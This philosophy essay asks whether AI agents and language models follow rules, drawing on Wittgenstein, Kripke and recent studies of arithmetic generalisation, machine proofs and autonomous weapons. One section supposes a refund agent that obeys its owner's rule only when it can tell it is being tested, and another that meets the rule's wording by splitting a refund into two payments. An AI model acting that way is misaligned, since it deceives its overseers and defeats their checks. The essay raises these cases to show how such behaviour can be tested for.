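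Suppose Priya runs an online shop and uses an AI agent to handle complaints. She has told it to ask her before refunding more than £50. In its first month it pays 200 smaller refunds and refers 11 larger requests to her, so it conforms to her rule every time. When a customer asks why he has to wait, it quotes the rule. If it later refunds £60 by mistake and Priya objects, it agrees that it should have asked. Like the till, the agent works with an expression of the rule, and it also says some of the things people say when they follow a rule.

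Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that an agent can't be following a rule because it only predicts words. The argument fails because later training aims at more than prediction, and because what training rewarded doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Similarly, evolution favoured bees that left more descendants, but that doesn't fully describe what a bee does when it dances.

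### Do models stand outside the practice?

A more serious argument starts from the idea that following a rule requires having a place in a practice. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people talk to language models, only the people can hold anyone to a norm. They decide whether an answer is correct, they are accountable for the consequences, and the answer has no standing until they accept it. If Priya's agent promises a customer his money by Friday, Priya has to keep the promise. Fenoglio follows Brandom in thinking that committing oneself to something means being among others who can challenge and sanction one for it. This criterion concerns a system's position, so no test of behaviour can show that a system meets it, however capable the system is. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

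The agent takes some part in the practice of correction, since Priya corrects it and it can correct her if she misquotes her own policy. Fenoglio could answer that the agent has nothing at stake when it is wrong. That seems right, but it is a point about accountability, and people can apparently follow rules without being accountable to anyone, as Ines does when she cuts notches on her tree. Or suppose that Nils's neighbours shun him so completely that they no longer challenge, fine or trust him. He still drives on the right and is annoyed with himself when he drifts to the left. It would be strange to say that his neighbours have stopped him from following the rules of the road by ignoring him.

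Fenoglio could object that Nils once belonged to the practice and the agent never did. But Nils's past matters mainly because of what it taught him to do, and if his abilities are relevant, the agent's are too. Fenoglio's argument is more convincing about responsibility. In 1999 Tanney distinguished being responsive to norms from being responsible to them, and Priya's customers would be right to hold her responsible for a broken promise.

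Natarajan reaches a similar conclusion by applying Proudfoot's three conditions. Language models have a thin social setting, because people question them and respond to their answers. They also have a training history, in which errors work like punishments and people's ratings work like rewards. Natarajan thinks they do not meet the remaining condition, which is to treat an answer as *correct* and not merely produce it.

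Researchers had found that language models, like people, reason better about believable statements than about nonsense. The models did better with puddles and seas, for example, than with imaginary "vuffs" and "feps". Natarajan argues that this needn't mean models give weight to what is true, and imagines "Medieval Chinchilla", a model trained only on medieval texts that describe the Earth as flat and at the centre of the universe. It would treat these claims as believable because they were in its texts. If Galileo told it about his evidence that the planets go round the Sun, it wouldn't change its answers. He might edit the model to put the Sun at the centre, but its answers could still have the Sun moving round the Earth. Natarajan bases this last point on research from 2024, which found that editing a model in this way doesn't bring its other beliefs into line.

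But a medieval reader with the same books would have found the same things believable. Editing a model is also unlike giving it evidence. If a surgeon inserted a single belief into someone's brain, it might clash with her other beliefs, but that wouldn't show that she was indifferent to the truth. It would be fairer to describe Galileo's observations to the model in conversation and see whether it drew the right consequences. Natarajan's thought experiment assumes that it wouldn't, but researchers could test this.

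### Can a finite training record fix a rule?

Even a trillion words of text is a finite record, so infinitely many rules fit it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use this point in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* to apply Kripke's argument about plus and quus to language models. They conclude that a high score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions, doesn't show that a model has learned a rule, even if the questions differ from its training examples. The benchmark only adds a finite number of cases to the record. Saying that training gave the model a disposition to add doesn't answer the sceptic, who will ask how we know it isn't a disposition to quadd.

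This argument applies to people as well. Jones had finitely many arithmetic lessons, and her teacher marked finitely many sums. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, points out that we give children exams and test computer chips, and accept the results even though they would never satisfy a sceptic. If we credit Jones with following a rule on this kind of evidence, we need a further reason not to credit a model.

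Barman and colleagues see one difference between a model and a speaker on Kripke's account. Other people keep correcting the speaker for as long as she speaks, whereas a model taking a test faces only "a frozen record of judgments" about fixed cases. This is true of benchmarks, but Priya can correct her agent every day. The difference also reflects how we test models more than what they can do, since a child taking a printed exam alone faces a frozen record too.

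Barman and colleagues also say that the problem of plus and quus predicts that a model will fail on longer sums if it hasn't learned the rule. But Kripke's argument doesn't predict this, because it would apply just as well to a model that never got a sum wrong. Their recommendation to test models on systematically harder cases is still good, but it rests on the ordinary suspicion that a model's success depends on how familiar the questions are.

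### Proofs by language models

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) try to use the argument about finite records without being sceptical about everyone. They suppose that language models one day become good enough at proofs to pass every test mathematicians set them. A model might still have picked up a concept slightly different from ours, for example by treating 2 + 2 as 5 on line 1,389 of a proof and as 4 everywhere else. They assume that models don't follow rules, rather than claiming that this possibility shows they can't, and ask whether mathematicians could trust them anyway.

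Tanswell and Berg consider the objection that a human colleague might have a deviant concept too. They reply that their argument is targeted, not sceptical. Human beings have similar bodies and cultures, and long experience shows that they rarely extend mathematical concepts in wildly different ways and are easily corrected when they do. Language models have already behaved strangely, which gives us positive reasons for doubt. Tanswell and Berg therefore think that a mathematician who accepts a theorem only because a reliable model has produced a proof may have excellent evidence, but not *mathematical* justification. Her evidence resembles the result of the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is almost certainly prime.

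Tanswell and Berg report that early models could reliably give the standard proof that √2 is irrational but often failed to prove the same of √3, which is good evidence that the models were relying on memory. They add that the best models had become much better by the time their article went to press, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had claimed gold-medal-level results in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If such strange errors keep getting rarer, the targeted argument will lose much of its force, leaving something closer to the sceptical argument that applies to everyone. Tanswell and Berg could still point to the biological differences between models and people, but models learn from what people have written, so they aren't completely cut off from human culture.

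A mathematician can also read the proof. If she can see that each step follows from the ones before it, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Tanswell and Berg give the example of a random number generator that happens to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. It isn't following "add 2", but the numbers still accord with that rule. Likewise, a proof can be valid even if its author wasn't following the rules of logic.

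Tanswell and Berg think that checking a long proof helps much less than it seems to. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term *reverse centaur* for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. Mathematicians often check one another's proofs by looking at the main ideas, since a competent author won't get the routine parts wrong. But a model might make a mistake anywhere, in prose that sounds authoritative. As its mistakes become rarer, readers will find it harder to stay alert. They argue that a computer check can't supply mathematical justification either.

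Checking a 300-page proof is hard in these ways, but that doesn't show that a checked proof fails to justify its conclusion. Mathematicians have had similar trouble with one another's work. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and even people who worked on it expect it to contain errors, which they believe they could fix. Mathematicians still broadly accept it.

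### Testing models on new cases

On Tanney's view, Greta's guests needn't test her unless they have a particular reason to suspect an accident. With language models, we often have such a reason. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can answer correctly because the test questions were in its training text, or because it relies on a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers. Testing the model on new cases can help rule out both explanations.

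Barman and colleagues tried this with 214 school mathematics problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. They asked each model to write a general formula for her income, which is (a − b − c) × d. Then they had it apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure but a different story. A laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each, so the answer is $3,485. They also had each model solve the second problem directly.

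Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the problems directly, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they had to find a formula and apply it, Qwen3-32B got 86.9% right and Qwen3-8B got 72.0%. Their direct answers alone would not have shown this large difference.

The researchers then used much larger quantities in the second problem. Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula for 191 of the original problems. It answered 181 of these correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the largest numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, answered 2.3% of all 214 problems correctly with the largest numbers. These weren't among the strongest models of 2026, and the results don't show how the strongest would do.

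The failures also don't show that Qwen3-32B had the wrong rule about eggs and ceramic blanks. A pupil who writes (a − b − c) × d and then makes a mistake in a long multiplication has still understood the problem. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* makes a similar point about an older model, o1-mini, which multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A nine-year-old who could multiply four-digit numbers would pass her exam, which wouldn't include the longer multiplications. The results from Barman and colleagues do show that stating a rule correctly and applying it correctly are separate abilities, as Ryle thought.

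In another experiment, Barman and colleagues trained small models on 50,000 additions with numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on longer numbers:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
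| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

Like Wittgenstein's pupil, these models did well up to a certain point and then went wrong, but the pupil went on in a way that made sense to him. A model that gets a 17-digit sum wrong may not be following a different rule at all. It may just have trouble with long numbers, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate this from an inability to add. When they gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about the position of each digit, without telling it how to carry, its score rose from 0% to 73% with one or two more digits and from 0% to 34% with three or four more. So part of the difficulty was probably lining up the digits.

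The evidence that language models follow rules is stronger in grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to treat "keys" as the subject. A model that had learned to make the verb agree with the nearest noun would choose "is", although it would get most short sentences right. Millière and Buckner report a study by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models only on text in which the verb comes right next to its subject. The models still chose the correct verb in new sentences with many words between the two. As in the wug test, memory can't explain this result, which also counts against the nearest-noun rule.

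In another study that Millière and Buckner describe, Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased the information inside a network about whether a noun was singular or plural, and the model became worse at choosing the verb. This showed that the model used the information, which merely finding it in the network would not have shown. Fodor would welcome this result, since something that encodes grammatical number helps to cause what the model writes. But the result doesn't show that the model contains a statement of the rule, and Quine could still ask which of several equivalent rules it uses.

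### Right answers and stated methods

Testing a model on new cases can't always show how it gets its answers, so Barman and colleagues gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers: add the last digits and anything carried, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits, and repeat until no digits are left. The models had to write out every stage as well as the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right, but it wrote every stage correctly in only 24 of those 90.

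The model may have found most of the other 66 sums by a different method, or it may have made slips in reporting the method it used. Either way, its correct answers are weak evidence that it followed the procedure. A teacher who found 66 correct sums with faulty working would wonder whether the pupil had copied the answers. But the written procedure and the rule of addition should be judged separately. Even if the model didn't follow the procedure, it conformed to the rule of addition 90 times, and that wasn't luck. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew, to 39% at 35 digits.

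A similar experiment gave models an explicit test for geometrical properties, such as whether three points lie on one line, and asked them to show their calculation before answering yes or no. Only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave sound calculations for nearly all of their correct answers. A model could get half of these questions right by guessing, and the calculations help to rule that out.

*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* casts doubt on whether we can learn a model's method just by asking it, because the steps a model writes out are more of its output and needn't describe the process that led to the answer. When a child shows her working, we normally assume that she got her answer that way. There is some evidence that models can report on their own workings. Fenoglio describes a study in which Jack Lindsey inserted a representation of a known concept into a model's network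 and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed. The ability he found was limited and highly unreliable. People can be wrong about their reasons too, as Huckleberry Finn was, but we have much more experience of judging when to believe them.

Researchers can also look inside the network for the method it uses. Barman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and others, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate rules of thumb rather than one general procedure. This needn't count against the models, any more than Mette's habits counted against her English. But rules of thumb are more likely to leave gaps than a general procedure, so the finding is a reason to test the models on unusual sums.

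Examining a model's inner state isn't a substitute for such tests. Barman and colleagues tried to read the last digit of a sum from the inner state of Llama-3.2-1B just before it answered. They succeeded only 12.7% of the time after ordinary training, and 84.8% of the time after training designed to make such information available. But the model trained in the second way got almost every sum wrong when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those used in its training.

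### An agent that can tell when someone is testing it

Suppose Priya tests her agent further by writing to it as 60 different customers, each asking for an £80 refund, and it refers every request to her. The agent is then very unlikely to be deciding at random. But if all 60 orders are missing from the shop's records, the agent could tell them apart from real orders. It may refer requests to her only when the orders are fake, just as Hugo might stop only where there is a camera. Testing it with more invented customers wouldn't rule this out.

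This is less far-fetched than the suspicion that Greta has a secret policy about milk. People rank a model's answers as part of its training, so it could learn to do what looks good to them rather than what they want done. Such an agent might conform perfectly whenever Priya was checking. She needs to use tests that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary work, or review its real refunds afterwards. She could also compare what it does when she tells it that somebody will check with what it does when she tells it that nobody will, though it might not believe her.

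Priya should also test for rival rules. Her agent may have learned to refer any *single* payment over £50. A customer who wants £80 for a broken lamp could then ask for £40 twice. If the agent pays both sums, it has kept to the wording of the rule, but Priya would say it had missed the point. If she explains this, and the agent then refers a customer who asks for four payments of £20, she has some evidence that it took in the correction and didn't just apologise.

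Passing such tests wouldn't refute Kripke's sceptic or give the agent the position in a practice that Fenoglio requires. On Tanney's approach, it would still be reasonable to credit the agent with the ability. The credit should be limited to what the tests covered. If a new employee handles refunds well, we also assume that she will notice if a customer threatens to hurt someone. That assumption relies on what we know about people, so Priya can't make it about her agent without checking. Ryle would add that she needs to know whether the agent is trying to get things right. Its responses to correction are her best evidence, but they aren't conclusive, because its training may have rewarded agreeing with criticism.

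### Must an autonomous weapon follow the laws of war?

Priya can live with an occasional mistaken refund. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that we should develop weapons that select and attack targets on their own, because they might keep to the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't get angry or frightened. Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities, so Arkin thinks a robot doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

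Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, asks whether lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) would have to follow the laws of war or only conform to them. Following them is harder than it sounds. One treaty requires military forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, so what it demands depends almost entirely on what counts as reasonable. Another forbids killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally understood as a ban on assassination, though nobody could work that out from the wording alone.

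Schieman considers the objection that none of this matters if the weapon does what the law requires. If machines that merely conformed killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, everyone might be better off. Schieman has some sympathy with this objection and doesn't claim to refute it, but thinks that such conformity might be accidental by Boghossian's standards. Suppose engineers train a weapon on examples of lawful actions without giving it any representation of the laws. According to Schieman, it won't learn that it must never deliberately target civilians, but at best something very similar, such as a rule against targeting them *other things being equal*. The engineers can't tell from looking at the network which rule it has learned.

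For example, suppose that in all the training data the fighters carried rifles and the civilians didn't. The weapon may learn not to fire at people without rifles, instead of learning not to fire at civilians. It would then make no mistakes until it encountered a shepherd who carried a rifle to protect his flock. An army that cares only about conformity still has a reason to find out which rule the weapon has learned, because only the rule about civilians protects the shepherd.

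Schieman doubts that a weapon could extend a law to new cases without an explicit representation of it. But evidence from language models suggests that an explicit representation isn't enough. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a list were positive, and told it to go through the list from left to right and answer no if it found a counterexample. The instruction helped with short and medium lists, but the model still failed on long ones. A weapon might similarly contain the words "never target civilians" and fail to apply them to the shepherd. The grammar study also doesn't support the claim that an explicit statement is always necessary, since its models extended a rule to new sentences without anyone stating it. However, trusting a weapon to follow a rule would take far more evidence than trusting a language model to use verbs correctly.

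Soldiers can also misapply the law, but Schieman argues that, with rare exceptions, even those who break it can understand what it requires. Their commanders can remind them of it, and a court can ask what they intended. If a weapon kills the shepherd, engineers can retrain it, but nobody may have intended to kill a civilian. This is a reason to want people who are answerable for what the weapon does, even if the weapon follows rules in every sense that matters for arithmetic.

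A weapon could also follow every applicable rule and still act badly. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. Schieman reports that the rules for particular operations have often allowed soldiers to fire at unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be helping the wounded, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A machine that kept to both sets of rules might fire at a family driving an injured man to hospital in an unmarked car.

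*Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) discusses McDowell's argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that no set of rules can capture a moral outlook, so adding more rules can never be enough. This is hard to accept because acting well seems to be a way of acting rationally, which requires consistency, and it seems that people can only be consistent by following some general rule. McDowell thinks Wittgenstein showed that this last assumption is a prejudice. On his view, a kind person may treat people consistently because she sees what each situation calls for, though no one could write it all down.

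If McDowell is right, programmers who try to list everything a machine must do will leave something out, as Jean Kerr did with the daisies. The argument doesn't obviously count against machines that learn from examples, since they don't depend on a complete list. But they would be harder to test. Barman and colleagues could work out the right answer to every new sum in advance and compare it with what the model wrote. For the car with the injured man, examiners would have to rely on their own moral judgement, and they might disagree.
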